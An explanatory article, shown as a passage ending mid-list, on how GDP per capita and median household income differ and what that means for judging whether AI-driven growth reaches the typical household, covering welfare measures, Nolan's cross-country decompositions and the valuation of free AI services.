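# Median Income and GDP per Capita as Measures of Whether AI-Driven Growth Reaches the Typical Worker

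## What GDP per capita and median income measure

Economists and journalists often use GDP per capita and median income to describe how well off a country's people are. GDP per capita is the value of everything a country produces in a year, divided by its population. Median household income is the income of the household in the middle, with half of households above it and half below. Both tend to rise in a growing economy, but they can rise at different rates. This difference matters more with artificial intelligence, which may raise output while taking over work that people are now paid to do. If AI makes an economy much richer, median income will show whether the household in the middle is richer too.

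Median income is the obvious measure of whether growth reaches the typical worker, since GDP per capita can rise while the person in the middle gains nothing. But the official US median covers households rather than individuals, counts cash income but not noncash benefits, and comes from an annual survey.

### Output and its average

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), a US government statistical agency, compiles GDP as part of the national accounts, its record of what the country produces, earns and spends. BEA's *Glossary* (2019) defines GDP as the market value of the goods, services and structures an economy produces in a period, minus the value of the goods and services used up in production. The subtraction prevents double counting. If a bakery buys $30 of flour and sells $100 of bread, the bakery adds $70 to GDP, and the farmer and the miller account for the other $30.

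BEA calculates GDP in two ways. The spending approach adds consumption, private investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracts imports. The income approach adds employees' pay, businesses' operating surplus, taxes on production (minus subsidies) and the wear on buildings and equipment. The two totals should match, and differ in practice only because BEA estimates them from largely separate data.

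The income side of GDP helps show who gains from growth. The labor share is the part of an economy's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits, and the capital share is the rest. Bureau of Labor Statistics data put the US labor share at 67.8 percent in 1987 and 58.4 percent in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), a paper on how automation can lower the labor share and raise wages at once. Levels differ a good deal by method, so only changes within a single series mean much. Among papers from 2026, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* gives a current figure of 54.1 percent, while *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, starts from 60 percent.

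BEA publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP, the first about a month after the quarter ends, and revises at least the last three years every summer. It states quarterly figures at annual rates, so the dollar total for a quarter is about four times what the country produced in those three months. GDP per capita is the annual figure divided by the whole population, including children and retirees. It is a mean, the amount each person would get if GDP were divided equally. It overstates the income available to distribute, because part of GDP only replaces worn-out equipment.

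Comparing GDP per capita or median income across years requires a deflator, a price index used to remove inflation from a money figure. If incomes rise 5 percent while prices rise 3 percent, real income rises about 1.9 percent (1.05 divided by 1.03). BEA's GDP price index follows the prices of what the country produces, including exports and business investment. The Census Bureau's annual report on household income, *Income in the United States*, uses consumer price indexes, which follow the prices of what households buy. Because the indexes differ, real GDP per capita and real median income can grow at different rates even when the unadjusted figures grow at the same rate.

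### The income of the middle household

The Census Bureau calculates the official US median household income from the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey also used to measure unemployment. According to the Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Income*, the survey includes additional questions about income each February, March and April. Interviewers ask how much every household member aged 15 or over received in the previous calendar year from 18 kinds of source, including wages, Social Security, dividends and alimony. The Bureau publishes the results in September. It put median household income at $83,730 for 2024. On this schedule, a change in incomes that began in January 2026 will first appear in the official median in September 2027, well over a year after it could have affected GDP.

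What the survey collects is money income, the Bureau's headline concept: regular cash income before tax. The Census Bureau's *Subject Definitions* exclude capital gains, the profit from selling an asset for more than it cost. They also exclude benefits in kind, such as food stamps and health cover, and an employer's payments into a pension or medical plan. Money income does include cash transfers. Transfers are government payments and benefits for which nothing is produced in return, so Social Security pensions and unemployment benefit count toward the median while public health insurance does not. (GDP excludes transfers altogether. The money enters GDP only when the recipients spend it.)

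Disposable income is what remains after a household has paid its taxes and received its cash transfers. Definitions differ on which other benefits to count. The survey-based version in the Congressional Research Service's *A Guide to Describing the Income Distribution* (2015) adds food aid, school lunches and housing subsidies, but not government health insurance. The Bureau of Economic Analysis starts from personal income, a national total of what people receive from work, property and transfers, and subtracts personal taxes. Its total includes medical benefits and employers' insurance contributions. The Census Bureau also uses "personal income" as the heading for its tables on individuals, where it means one person's money income.

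The definition of income greatly affects how many households fall into each income bracket. Congressional Research Service figures based on Census data show that in 2007, 20.3 percent of US households had $100,000 or more in money income, but only 11.8 percent had that much in disposable income. While 4.0 percent of households had no market income (income from private sources, before government help), only 0.5 percent had no disposable income. Two people can disagree about the "typical" income, both using correct figures, without noticing that they define income differently.

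### Five households

As a simple example, an economy has five households of equal size, and all its output becomes their income. Output then rises by 100, and the whole increase goes to the richest household.

| Household | Income before | Income after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 60 |
| D | 80 | 80 |
| E | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 600 |
| Mean | 100 | 120 |
| Median | 60 | 60 |

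The mean rises by 20 percent and the median does not change. An extra dollar raises the mean by the same amount whoever receives it, because the mean depends only on total income and the number of households. The median is the income of the middle household when all are ranked by income. If the same 100 had been divided among all five households in proportion to their incomes, the mean would still have risen to 120, but the median would have risen to 72.

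*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) includes the same contrast in its illustrative AI scenarios, with one case in which everyone's income grows by the same percentage and another in which the additional income goes only to the top fifth of the distribution (here, household E).

Even before the growth, the mean was well above the median, and four of the five households were below "average". This is usual for incomes because hardly anyone has an income much below zero, while there is no upper limit. The distribution is therefore skewed to the right, with most households clustered at lower incomes and a long, thin tail of higher ones. The few incomes in the tail add a lot to total income but little to the number of households, so they raise the mean and barely change the median. The San Francisco Fed calculated from Census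 data that mean US household income in 2016 was $83,143, 41 percent above the median of $59,039.

The median also doesn't reflect some changes in income. If household A's income dropped from 20 to 5, the median would still be 60. It would also still be 60 if C lost a job and fell to 30 while B was promoted and rose to 60, because the median is the income of whichever household is in the middle, and that household may differ each year. The median can therefore hold steady even when households that used to be in the middle have lost a good deal of income.

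### Person, household and worker

The statistics contain at least three versions of "the person in the middle," and those versions can fare differently in the same year.

GDP per capita is GDP divided by the whole population, and the Census Bureau's per capita income is also an average over "every man, woman, and child". The Bureau's median income for individuals covers only people aged 15 and over who have some income. It includes students with summer jobs, whose low incomes pull the median down, but leaves out a parent at home with no income, even in a well-off household.

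A household is everyone who lives in one housing unit, whether a family, a group of roommates or someone living alone. Its income depends on how many earners live there as well as on what each earns. When a grown son with a job moves back in with his parents, two households become one with a higher income, though nobody has had a raise. An income of $52,000 also goes further for two people than for four. Researchers correct for this with equivalized income, which adjusts for the number of people who live on it. In *Household income growth is lagging behind GDP per capita. This is why*, Nolan, Roser and Thewissen describe the common method, which divides household income by the square root of household size. The four-person household then has $26,000 and the two-person household about $36,800. Median equivalized disposable income is therefore a better measure of how the middle person lives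 than median household income.

Neither GDP per capita nor median household income measures what the typical worker earns. The Census Bureau defines earnings as wages, salaries and self-employment income, and it usually reports the median for people who worked at least 35 hours a week for at least 50 weeks of the year. Median household income also covers retired households, which have no such worker and get their income from pensions and savings. The household and worker figures do not always move together. The Census Bureau's *Median Income of Asian and Hispanic Households Rose From 2023 to 2024* (2025) reports that the median earnings of Black full-time, year-round workers rose 2.3 percent after inflation between 2019 and 2024, while the change in the median income of Black households was too small to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence that the two measures diverged, because their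 percentage changes did not differ significantly from each other.

The distinction between household income and full-time earnings could matter much more with AI. Suppose both partners in every couple work full-time and earn 40 each, and then software replaces one of the two jobs. Household income halves, from 80 to 40. Median full-time earnings stay at 40, because the displaced partners are no longer counted. If pay varied and employers cut their lowest-paid jobs first, median earnings among the remaining workers would go up.

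News reports often blur these distinctions, which leaves the figures unchanged but changes whom they appear to describe. *Americans' average household incomes are higher than ever, Census data shows* (Miller, 2026) has "average" in its title but reports a median. The summary of CBS News' *Americans' incomes hit a record high in 2025* describes a 2.5 percent rise in the typical household's "annual earnings" since 2019, although the Census figure for households also includes pensions, dividends and cash benefits.

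### Why AI raises the question

Most middle-income households live mainly on their pay, so growth reaches them mostly through wages. Software that does paid work can weaken that link. In a model by Korinek and colleagues, production consists of many tasks, and firms assign each one to labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, firms move more cognitive tasks to capital. Output rises, some workers have to look for jobs elsewhere, and demand for capital raises its owners' returns.

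When the labor share falls, workers' pay can grow more slowly than GDP even if wages rise. If output rises from 100 to 120 while the labor share falls from 60 to 55 percent, workers' total pay rises from 60 to 66, a 10 percent gain in an economy that has grown by 20 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds this pattern in a calibrated model, where AI raises the wage but output rises faster, so income shifts toward capital.

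There is a reasonable argument that the shift of income from labor to capital is temporary. In standard long-run theory, investors keep adding machines until the return on capital falls back to its usual level, and then all the gains from higher productivity go to wages. Korinek and colleagues accept this for the long run but assume that capital cannot adjust fast enough for it to happen by 2030. Labor's share of income falls in all three of their scenarios, which they present as comparisons of assumptions, not forecasts. Much of the disagreement about AI and ordinary incomes is about how long the adjustment would take.

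A lower labor share also does not determine what happens to the median. *Resolving the automation paradox* treats greater inequality as the necessary result because capital ownership is so uneven, but that holds only as long as ownership stays uneven and governments do not offset the effect. In the five-household economy, the extra 100 might be profit from firms that household E owns. If the government taxed E by 50 and paid 10 to every household, mean disposable income would still be 120, and the median would rise from 60 to 70.

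## Which average better represents welfare

Taxing household E and paying 10 to every household would leave all five better off than before the economy grew. The best-known argument for judging an economy by its mean relies on this possibility. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each published a version in 1939, and economists call it the compensation test:

1. A person's welfare depends on what that person can buy.
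2. If a country's total income rises, the winners have gained more than the losers have lost.
3. The winners could therefore repay every loser in full and still be ahead.
4. Whether they do repay them is a separate decision about taxes and benefits, which a government can make once the income exists.

On this argument, GDP per capita measures how much there is to share, and questions about who gets it belong elsewhere.

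Suppose E gains 150 while C loses 50, so that total income rises from 500 to 600. If transfers cost nothing, E could give C 50 and keep 100 of the gain. But taxes discourage some work and investment, and governments spend money collecting them. If 30 cents of every dollar E pays is lost in these ways, repaying C costs E about 71, which E can afford out of 150. If E had gained only 60, the mean would still have risen, but E could not have fully repaid C without ending up worse off than at the start.

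The larger problem is that the compensation test doesn't require anyone to pay compensation. If the government doesn't intervene, the mean has risen by 20 percent, but C's income has fallen from 60 to 10 and E keeps the money that could have made up the loss. The test shows that growth could make everyone better off, which is a weaker claim than that growth has raised welfare. *Beyond GDP* (Johnston 2026) recounts that Simon Kuznets, who drew up early US national income accounts, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its national income.

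The case for the median rests on a narrower question, how the person in the middle lives. The mean is a poor guide to this because no household in the five-household economy has the mean income, whereas the median is the income of an actual household. A few enormous incomes, or a few mistakes in recording them, also barely affect the median.

The case for median income depends largely on asking how the typical household is doing. Someone who cares mainly about the poorest, or about total welfare, has no reason to start from the median household.

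### The median in household surveys

*The Median Is the Message* (Birdsall and Meyer, 2014) argues that development agencies should publish median consumption or income per person alongside GDP per capita. The paper uses World Bank collections of household surveys, mostly consumption surveys, from poor and middle-income countries. Countries with similar output had very different medians. At a GDP per capita of about $6,000, median consumption ranged from just over $3 a day in China to just over $9 in Ukraine. Angola was close to being classified by the World Bank as upper-middle-income, yet its median was $1.40 a day. The Philippines had about half of Angola's national income per person but a median about 70 percent higher.

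They also tested whether the median could help track inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has everything. Between about 1995 and 2010, the Gini fell in 28 of the 50 countries they studied, and the median grew faster than the mean in 26 of those. The Gini rose in the other 22, and the median grew more slowly than the mean in 18 of those. In South Africa, median consumption grew 1.95 percent a year and the mean 3.42 percent, while in Mexico the median grew 1.86 percent and the mean 1.44 percent.

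This is decent evidence that comparing the two averages picks up most changes in inequality. The comparison did worse when inequality was rising, missing 4 of the 22 cases (Mauritania, Cambodia, Honduras and Bolivia). This evidence also shows little about welfare, because the Gini is only one way of weighing incomes, and Birdsall and Meyer accept that no inequality measure is objective.

Their test took the mean and the median from the same surveys. They call it "silly" to combine a national-accounts mean with a survey median, because the relationship between the two sources varies across countries and over time. Comparing GDP per capita with median household income does roughly that, so part of any gap may come from the difference between sources rather than from who gained.

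### Where the median goes wrong

Economists usually want a welfare measure to satisfy two principles. The measure should rise if one household gains and nobody loses. It should also rise if a richer household gives money to a poorer one without becoming the poorer of the two, a requirement called the Pigou-Dalton transfer principle.

The table shows five changes, each made separately to the original incomes of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 300. The last two columns use formulas, explained below, from the economists Amartya Sen and Anthony Atkinson.

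| Case | Mean | Median | Sen | Atkinson (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting incomes | 100 | 60 | 52.0 | 64.9 |
| E gains 100 | 120 | 60 | 56.0 | 68.8 |
| C gains 100 | 120 | 80 | 65.6 | 79.0 |
| A falls from 20 to 0 | 96 | 60 | 44.8 | 0 |
| C gives 10 to A | 100 | 50 | 53.6 | 67.9 |
| E gives 10 to B | 100 | 60 | 54.4 | 67.4 |

The median breaks both principles. It stays at 60 whether E gains 100 or A loses everything. If C gains 100, the median rises only from 60 to 80, because D becomes the middle household.

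Transfers cause more problems for the median. When C gives 10 to A, the gap between them narrows, but the median falls from 60 to 50 and the ratio of mean to median rises from 1.67 to 2, as if the economy had become more unequal. Birdsall and Meyer concede in a footnote that their ratio breaks the transfer principle. When E gives 10 to B, the median doesn't change, because B is still below C. E would have to give B more than 20 to change it. Aaberge and Atkinson's *The median as watershed* therefore distinguishes transfers across the median from transfers on one side of it.

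The mean does rise with every gain, whoever receives it. But no transfer ever changes it, so it breaks the transfer principle too.

### Sen's and Atkinson's measures

Sen proposed in 1976 that economists multiply mean income by one minus the Gini coefficient:

welfare = mean × (1 − G)

The five households have a Gini of 0.48, so the result is 100 × 0.52 = 52. A weighted average of the five incomes gives the same number, with a weight of 9/25 for the poorest household and 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25 for the others. An extra dollar for A therefore counts nine times as much as an extra dollar for E. Because E's income still has a positive weight, Sen's figure rises to 56 when all the growth goes to the top.

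These weights depend only on rank, so B's dollar has the same weight whether C has slightly more than B or ten times as much. It isn't obvious why it should.

Atkinson's measure, from 1970, makes the judgment explicit. It is the equally distributed equivalent income, meaning the income that, if every household had it, would produce the same total welfare as the actual, unequal incomes. With n households whose incomes are y₁ to yₙ:

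equivalent income = [(y₁^(1−ε) + … + yₙ^(1−ε)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−ε))

Whoever uses the formula must choose ε, the degree of inequality aversion. If ε is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everybody and the result is the mean. If ε is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. (The formula would divide by zero at exactly 1, so economists use the value it approaches, the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n incomes.) If ε is 2, a dollar is worth four times as much to that person. For the five households, these choices give 100, 64.9 and 46.5.

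The income data cannot settle which of those figures is right. The High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP (2026), which the UN secretary-general set up to recommend measures that complement GDP, faced the same problem. It noted that combining income with inequality requires a judgment about how averse a society is to inequality, and its members could not agree on a headline figure. Its proposed indicators include household disposable income per person, which is a mean, and the Gini, but not median income. The group also described an option to adjust the income figure for inequality, using the Gini, Atkinson's index or the income share of the richest 1 percent.

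Atkinson's measure also has a practical defect. At ε = 1 or above, a single household with no income brings the whole figure to zero, as in the table. In 2007, 4.0 percent of US households had no market income, according to the Congressional Research Service. Researchers have to leave such households out, replace the zeros with small positive amounts, or use an income definition with few zeros, and the choice can change the result substantially.

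### Nolan's case for the median over adjusted GDP

If inequality were the only reason median income falls behind output, adjusting output for inequality would be enough. Nolan (2019), in *The Median Versus Inequality-Adjusted GDP as Core Indicator*, tested this in 26 rich countries, mostly from the 1980s to the early 2010s. He compared growth in each country's median equivalized disposable income with growth in its gross national income (GNI) per head. GNI is GDP plus income residents receive from abroad, minus income that goes to people abroad. He then repeated the comparison after multiplying GNI by one minus the Gini coefficient, as Sen suggested. The table shows annual growth after inflation, in percent, with each country's rank among the 26 in brackets.

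| Country | Median income | GNI per head | GNI per head × (1 − G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.32 (23rd) | 1.73 (10th) | 1.40 (18th) |
| United Kingdom | 1.56 (9th) | 1.52 (18th) | 1.24 (22nd) |
| Poland | 1.36 (12th) | 4.40 (1st) | 3.98 (1st) |
| Hungary | −0.22 (25th) | 1.82 (8th) | 1.79 (6th) |

The Gini adjustment moves the United States closer to its median ranking but leaves most of the gap between GNI growth and median growth. US GNI grew 1.41 percentage points a year faster than the median, and the adjustment removes 0.33 points of that. It moves the United Kingdom further from its median ranking. In Hungary, the median fell over two decades while adjusted GNI grew almost 1.8 percent a year. Nolan concludes that governments should monitor the median directly, since much of the gap comes from things a Gini can't correct for, such as shrinking households and income that never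 reaches households.

This is a strong case for the median as a measure of the middle, but Nolan also shows that the median is a poor guide to the bottom. Among working-age households, income at the 10th percentile (the level that a tenth of households fall below) grew 0.59 percent a year on average, about half the 1.20 percent at the median. In the United States, income at the 10th percentile fell slightly.

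### When the median and Atkinson's measure agree

There is one common case in which the median does satisfy people who care about the whole distribution. Birdsall and Meyer cite evidence that incomes in most countries are close to lognormal, which means that the logarithms of incomes follow a bell curve. Call the center of that curve m and its standard deviation σ, so that a larger σ means more inequality. Half of all logarithms lie below m, so the median income is exp(m). The mean is higher, at exp(m + σ²/2), because converting logarithms back into money stretches the high values more than the low ones. Dividing one by the other gives:

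median = mean × exp(−σ²/2)

If incomes are lognormal, the median equals Atkinson's measure with an inequality aversion (ε) of 1, because both equal exp(m), where m is the average of log income. For other values of ε, Atkinson's measure is mean × exp(−εσ²/2), where σ² is the variance of log income.

Suppose the mean rises by 20 percent while σ rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The factor exp(−σ²/2) falls from 0.726 to 0.667, so the median rises by about 10 percent (1.20 × 0.667 ÷ 0.726 = 1.10). The median therefore grows about half as much as the mean, although the Gini rises only from about 0.43 to 0.48. For someone with an ε of 2, the welfare gain is about 1 percent.

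The match depends on incomes being lognormal. Birdsall and Meyer report that mean US household income in 2012 was about 40 percent above the median, which corresponds to a σ of 0.82. A lognormal distribution with that σ has a Gini of about 0.44, but the actual Gini was almost 0.48, probably because of very high incomes. If AI adds mainly to the incomes of a small group of owners, it will push the distribution further from lognormal. In the five-household table, E's gain of 100 raises Atkinson's measure by 6 percent but leaves the median unchanged.

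### Adding leisure and length of life

Income is only part of what makes people well off. Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, built a measure that also includes leisure and length of life. They imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing how rich they will be or how long they will live. The measure, λ, is the factor by which everyone's consumption in the United States would have to be multiplied to make a random American life equally attractive. If λ is 0.8 for a country, living there is as good as living in the United States on 80 percent of American consumption.

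In the simplest version, consumption is lognormal and its value to a person rises with its logarithm. Then:

ln λ = ln(c ÷ c_US) + [v(ℓ) − v(ℓ_US)] − ½(σ² − σ_US²) + [(e − e_US) ÷ e_US] × u

Here c is mean consumption, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure, e is life expectancy and u is the average value of a year of life in that country. If two countries have the same leisure and life expectancy, only the consumption and inequality terms remain, and λ is the ratio of their median consumption.

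Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being*, a summary by Jones and Klenow, reports that in 2007 French GDP per person was 67 percent of the American figure and consumption only 60 percent, but France did better on other indicators. If σ were 0.6 in France and 0.8 in the United States (made-up values), the inequality term alone would raise France from 60 to 69 percent. *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare* (Bunker 2016) reports that Jones and Klenow's welfare figure grew about 3 percent a year from the 1980s to the mid-2000s, while income grew 2 percent.

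The formula treats time away from work as leisure, which is a weakness when measuring the effects of AI. If software replaces someone's job, their consumption falls but the leisure term v(ℓ) rises. In the formula, the free time partly offsets the lost income, even if the person is desperate to work.

### A Gini-adjusted GDP for monitoring AI

Kandasamy (2026), in *GAGI*, proposes that governments watch for harm from automation with an index close to Sen's measure. GAGI stands for Gini-Adjusted GDP per Capita Index:

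GAGI = [(1 − G) × real GDP per capita ÷ consumer price index], divided by its 2010 value

A figure above 1 is supposed to mean that inequality-adjusted prosperity has improved since 2010. Kandasamy calculated it for the G7 countries and found that GDP per capita ran ahead of GAGI in all seven. The gap was widest in the United States and was larger in every country after 2022. He says the timing matches the spread of generative AI but doesn't show that AI is the cause.

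Most of that gap appears to come from inflation. Real GDP is already adjusted for inflation, but the formula then divides it by consumer prices, adjusting for inflation a second time. Kandasamy defends this by correctly noting that the GDP deflator and the consumer price index cover different goods, but correcting for that would mean dividing unadjusted GDP by consumer prices once. Under the current formula, if nobody's real income changed and prices rose 2 percent a year, GAGI would fall about 2 percent a year.

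In Kandasamy's US figures, inflation lowers the index far more than inequality does. The Gini rose from 0.400 to 0.418, which lowers the index by 3 percent, while consumer prices rose 24.6 percent between January 2019 and March 2026, which lowers it by 20 percent. Inflation also drives his business-as-usual projection to 2035, which assumes 3 percent inflation, very little growth and a Gini that rises by 1.5 points in a decade. Over those ten years, inflation cuts the index by about a quarter, and the rise in the Gini cuts it by 2 or 3 percent. Kandasamy says he has not yet tried the version that deflates once and expects the difference to be minor, but it would be large.

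A corrected version would just be Sen's measure expressed as an index. It would be easy to compute from public data, but Nolan's results suggest it would still miss much of what happens to the middle of the income distribution. Kandasamy himself recommends reading GAGI alongside median income.

### Benefits that income doesn't count

All the income measures above, mean or median, leave out things people value but don't buy. New products are one example. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to capture them through the value of a statistical life, which economists work out from the extra pay that people require to accept a risk of death. If workers want $1,000 more a year for a job with one extra death per 10,000 workers, the implied value is $10 million. Since people pay more to stay alive when life is better, the growth of this value says something about how much better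 life has become:

growth in lifetime welfare = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate of impatience − interest rate

The last two terms correct for the fact that a dollar means less to people as they get richer. With this correction, US lifetime welfare has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while standard calculations from consumption suggest that it has roughly doubled. The result is very sensitive to the interest rate, because any error in it compounds over eight decades. If the right rate is 4 percentage points higher than the one used, welfare has fallen by more than half. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes another caveat to the estimate, that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as a loss of belief in heaven.

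Free AI services are easier to value. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 US users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment, offering each person one amount chosen at random between $1 and $500. From the answers, they estimated that users would need a mean payment of $124.50 a month in March 2026. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, most of which GDP leaves out because most users pay little or nothing. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure at $183 billion for July 2026, 58 percent more than a year earlier, although the value per user fell slightly after March.

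The median user would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month, which is under $140 a year, or less than 0.2 percent of the median household income for 2024. A small group of heavy users accounts for most of the total value. Because 44 percent of adults under 65 did not use these tools, the median adult gets less from them than the median user does. The survey may understate the value, since 12 percent of people turned down even $500 and someone might want far more than twelve times the monthly amount to go without chatbots for a year. It may also overstate the value, since nobody actually had to give them up. But the error would have to be very large for free chatbots to be a significant part of the typical household's living standard.

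Government statisticians have started to estimate GDP with free services included. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat these services as barter, in which the user receives something of value without paying money. According to BEA's summary of their work, *Estimating the Impact of “Free” AI Services on Growth and Productivity*, including free content would have added 0.09 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 1995 and 2022, and 0.22 points a year between 2022 and 2025. The authors think AI is the likely reason for the increase.

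If BEA adopted this method and the Census Bureau changed nothing, GDP per capita would grow faster, but growth in median household income would not change. The gap would widen because of services that anyone can use for free. A reader could easily mistake that for evidence that the gains from AI were going to the highest-income households.

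## Why GDP per capita can outgrow median household income

The gap between GDP per capita and median household income can widen even if no one at the top gets richer. Counting free AI services in GDP could cause this, but it can also happen under current methods, because the two measures differ in several ways unrelated to how income is distributed among households.

### From GDP per capita to the median

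It takes seven steps to get from GDP per capita to median equivalized disposable income:

1. Move from GDP to gross national income (GNI) by replacing income owed to foreigners, such as the profit of an American-owned factory in Ireland, with what residents earn abroad.
2. Subtract depreciation, the value that buildings, machines and software lose during the year. Owners have to spend this much just to keep what they have. The result is net national income (NNI).
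3. Subtract income that firms and governments keep, such as profits that companies don't pay out and taxes that fund public services. This leaves households' disposable income.
4. Switch from the national accounts to household surveys, which miss some of that income.
5. Adjust for household size.
6. Replace the GDP deflator with a consumer price index.
7. Replace the mean with the median.

Only the last step directly measures inequality among households.

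An adjustment between GDP per capita and median household income affects the gap in their growth rates only if its proportional size changes. If depreciation were always 15 percent of GDP, income before and after depreciation would grow at the same rate. If its share rose from 15 to 18 percent over ten years, income after depreciation would grow about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than GDP.

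Median household income can fall when households get smaller, even if income per person doesn't change. Suppose four people live together on $52,000, then split into two couples with $26,000 each. Income per person is still $13,000, but equivalized income, which divides household income by the square root of household size, drops from $26,000 to about $18,400 because each couple now needs its own kitchen and heating. This counts as a loss even if the couples moved apart because they could finally afford to. The Census Bureau doesn't adjust its official median for household size, so it would count one $52,000 household before the split and two $26,000 households after it.

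### What 27 countries show

*GDP per capita versus median household income*, by Nolan, Roser and Thewissen, measures most of these steps for 27 OECD countries. It uses OECD data on output, prices and population, and household incomes from the Luxembourg Income Study, which makes national household surveys comparable. The data start around 1980 for some countries and much later for others, and end in 2013 at the latest.

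The gap can be broken down by starting with annual growth in GDP per capita, then changing one thing at a time and recalculating. In the United States, GDP per capita grew 1.60 percent a year between 1979 and 2013. Adjusting for inflation with consumer prices instead of the GDP deflator lowers that to 1.00 percent, and switching from GDP to GNI raises it to 1.09 percent. Using mean income per person from household surveys lowers growth to 0.77 percent, adjusting that income for household size (equivalizing it) lowers it to 0.63 percent, and using the median instead of the mean lowers it to 0.32 percent. Over the 34 years, GDP per capita rose by about 72 percent and median equivalized income by 11 percent.

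GDP per capita grew faster than the median in 23 of the 27 countries. The gap averaged 0.57 percentage points a year, and most countries had a gap of 0.6 points or less. The US gap was 1.27 points. Only Poland, Hungary and Slovakia had wider gaps, and median growth was still strong in Poland and Slovakia. The table shows how much each change contributed to the gap, in percentage points a year. A negative number means the change narrowed the gap.

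| Country | Total gap | Deflator | GDP to GNI | GNI to survey mean | Household size | Mean to median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1979–2013 | 1.27 | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Germany, 1984–2010 | 1.09 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| United Kingdom, 1979–2010 | 0.21 | −0.38 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Spain, 1980–2010 | 0.20 | −0.17 | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
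| Ireland, 1987–2010 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
| Poland, 1992–2010 | 2.90 | 0.51 | −0.13 | 2.01 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Average of 27 countries | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

In the United States, the widening gap between mean and median income explains about a quarter of the difference between growth in GDP per capita and growth in median household income, and the choice of deflator explains almost half. Inequality by this measure rose slightly more in the United Kingdom, but consumer prices there rose more slowly than the GDP deflator, which more than offset the effect. In Ireland, GDP per capita outgrew median household income by about a percentage point a year even though inequality fell.

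Household size was the most consistent factor. It widened the gap in 25 countries, all except Denmark and Sweden, and contributed more than inequality in 17. The average Spanish household shrank from 3.7 people in 1980 to 2.7 in 2010. In a regression on 153 observations, median equivalized income fell by about 0.49 percent when average household size fell by 1 percent, holding income per person and the Gini constant. That is close to the 0.5 percent expected from dividing household income by the square root of household size.

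These are averages, and the contributions varied a lot over time. In the United States, the deflator added 1.02 points a year to the gap from 1986 to 1991 but only 0.20 from 2000 to 2004. The mean-to-median step added 1.60 points a year from 1991 to 1994, then narrowed the gap from 1997 to 2000. The order in which the steps are calculated matters much less. When Nolan and colleagues tried every possible order, the main change was that household size counted for somewhat more if they measured inequality before it.

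### Inequality in the other steps

Inequality probably caused more of the US gap than the quarter attributed to the mean-to-median step. Surveys capture the highest incomes poorly, so when the top 1 percent's incomes grow faster than everyone else's, much of the effect appears as a difference between GNI and survey income. Nolan and colleagues found that this difference grew faster where the top 1 percent's income share grew faster. This evidence is thin because their regression uses 59 observations and explains only about a fifth of the variation.

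The gap between GNI and mean income in household surveys combines depreciation, income that firms and governments keep, and income that surveys miss. For some countries, these can be partly separated using the national accounts. In the United States between 2000 and 2013, GNI per person grew 0.65 percent a year after consumer price inflation, while households' disposable income in the national accounts grew 0.92 percent, so firms and government were not taking a growing share. Household income growth falls to 0.81 percent without items that surveys usually leave out, such as the rent homeowners would have paid for their own homes. Mean income in the surveys grew 0.07 percent a year. Over 13 years, mean household income rose by about 11 percent in the adjusted national accounts and 1 percent in the surveys.

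The United States was the only one of 19 countries where survey income grew much more slowly than this adjusted measure. In several others, including France and Italy, survey income grew considerably faster than the measure. The income going to firms and government mattered more outside the United States. In the Netherlands, for example, GNI per person grew 1.29 percent a year between 1999 and 2010, but households' disposable income in the national accounts grew only 0.35 percent a year.

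### The choice of deflator

Between 1979 and 2013, the US GDP deflator rose 2.88 percent a year, or 163 percent in total, while the consumer price index (CPI) rose 3.49 percent a year, or 221 percent in total. Someone whose income rose from $10,000 to $32,100 over that period could buy about the same consumer goods as before, but their real income would be 22 percent higher if adjusted with the GDP deflator.

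Nolan and colleagues argue that this gap reflects real changes in the economy. The prices of investment goods, which households don't buy, rose more slowly than consumer prices, while housing costs rose relatively fast, so the prices of what American workers produced rose more slowly than the prices of what they bought.

Part of the difference probably comes from how statisticians build the CPI. Gindelsky and Martin (2025), in *Rethinking Inflation Heterogeneity*, compared it with the Bureau of Economic Analysis's price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). The PCE index also covers what others buy on households' behalf, such as care that Medicare pays for. Between 2000 and 2023, the CPI rose 2.54 percent a year and the PCE index 2.20 percent. Three things explain the difference of 0.34 points:

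- The CPI's formula uses fixed spending weights, which don't reflect people switching to goods whose prices rise less. This added 0.14 points.
- Differences in the data behind the weights, along with some smaller factors, added 0.35 points.
- Differences in what the two indexes cover subtracted 0.15 points.

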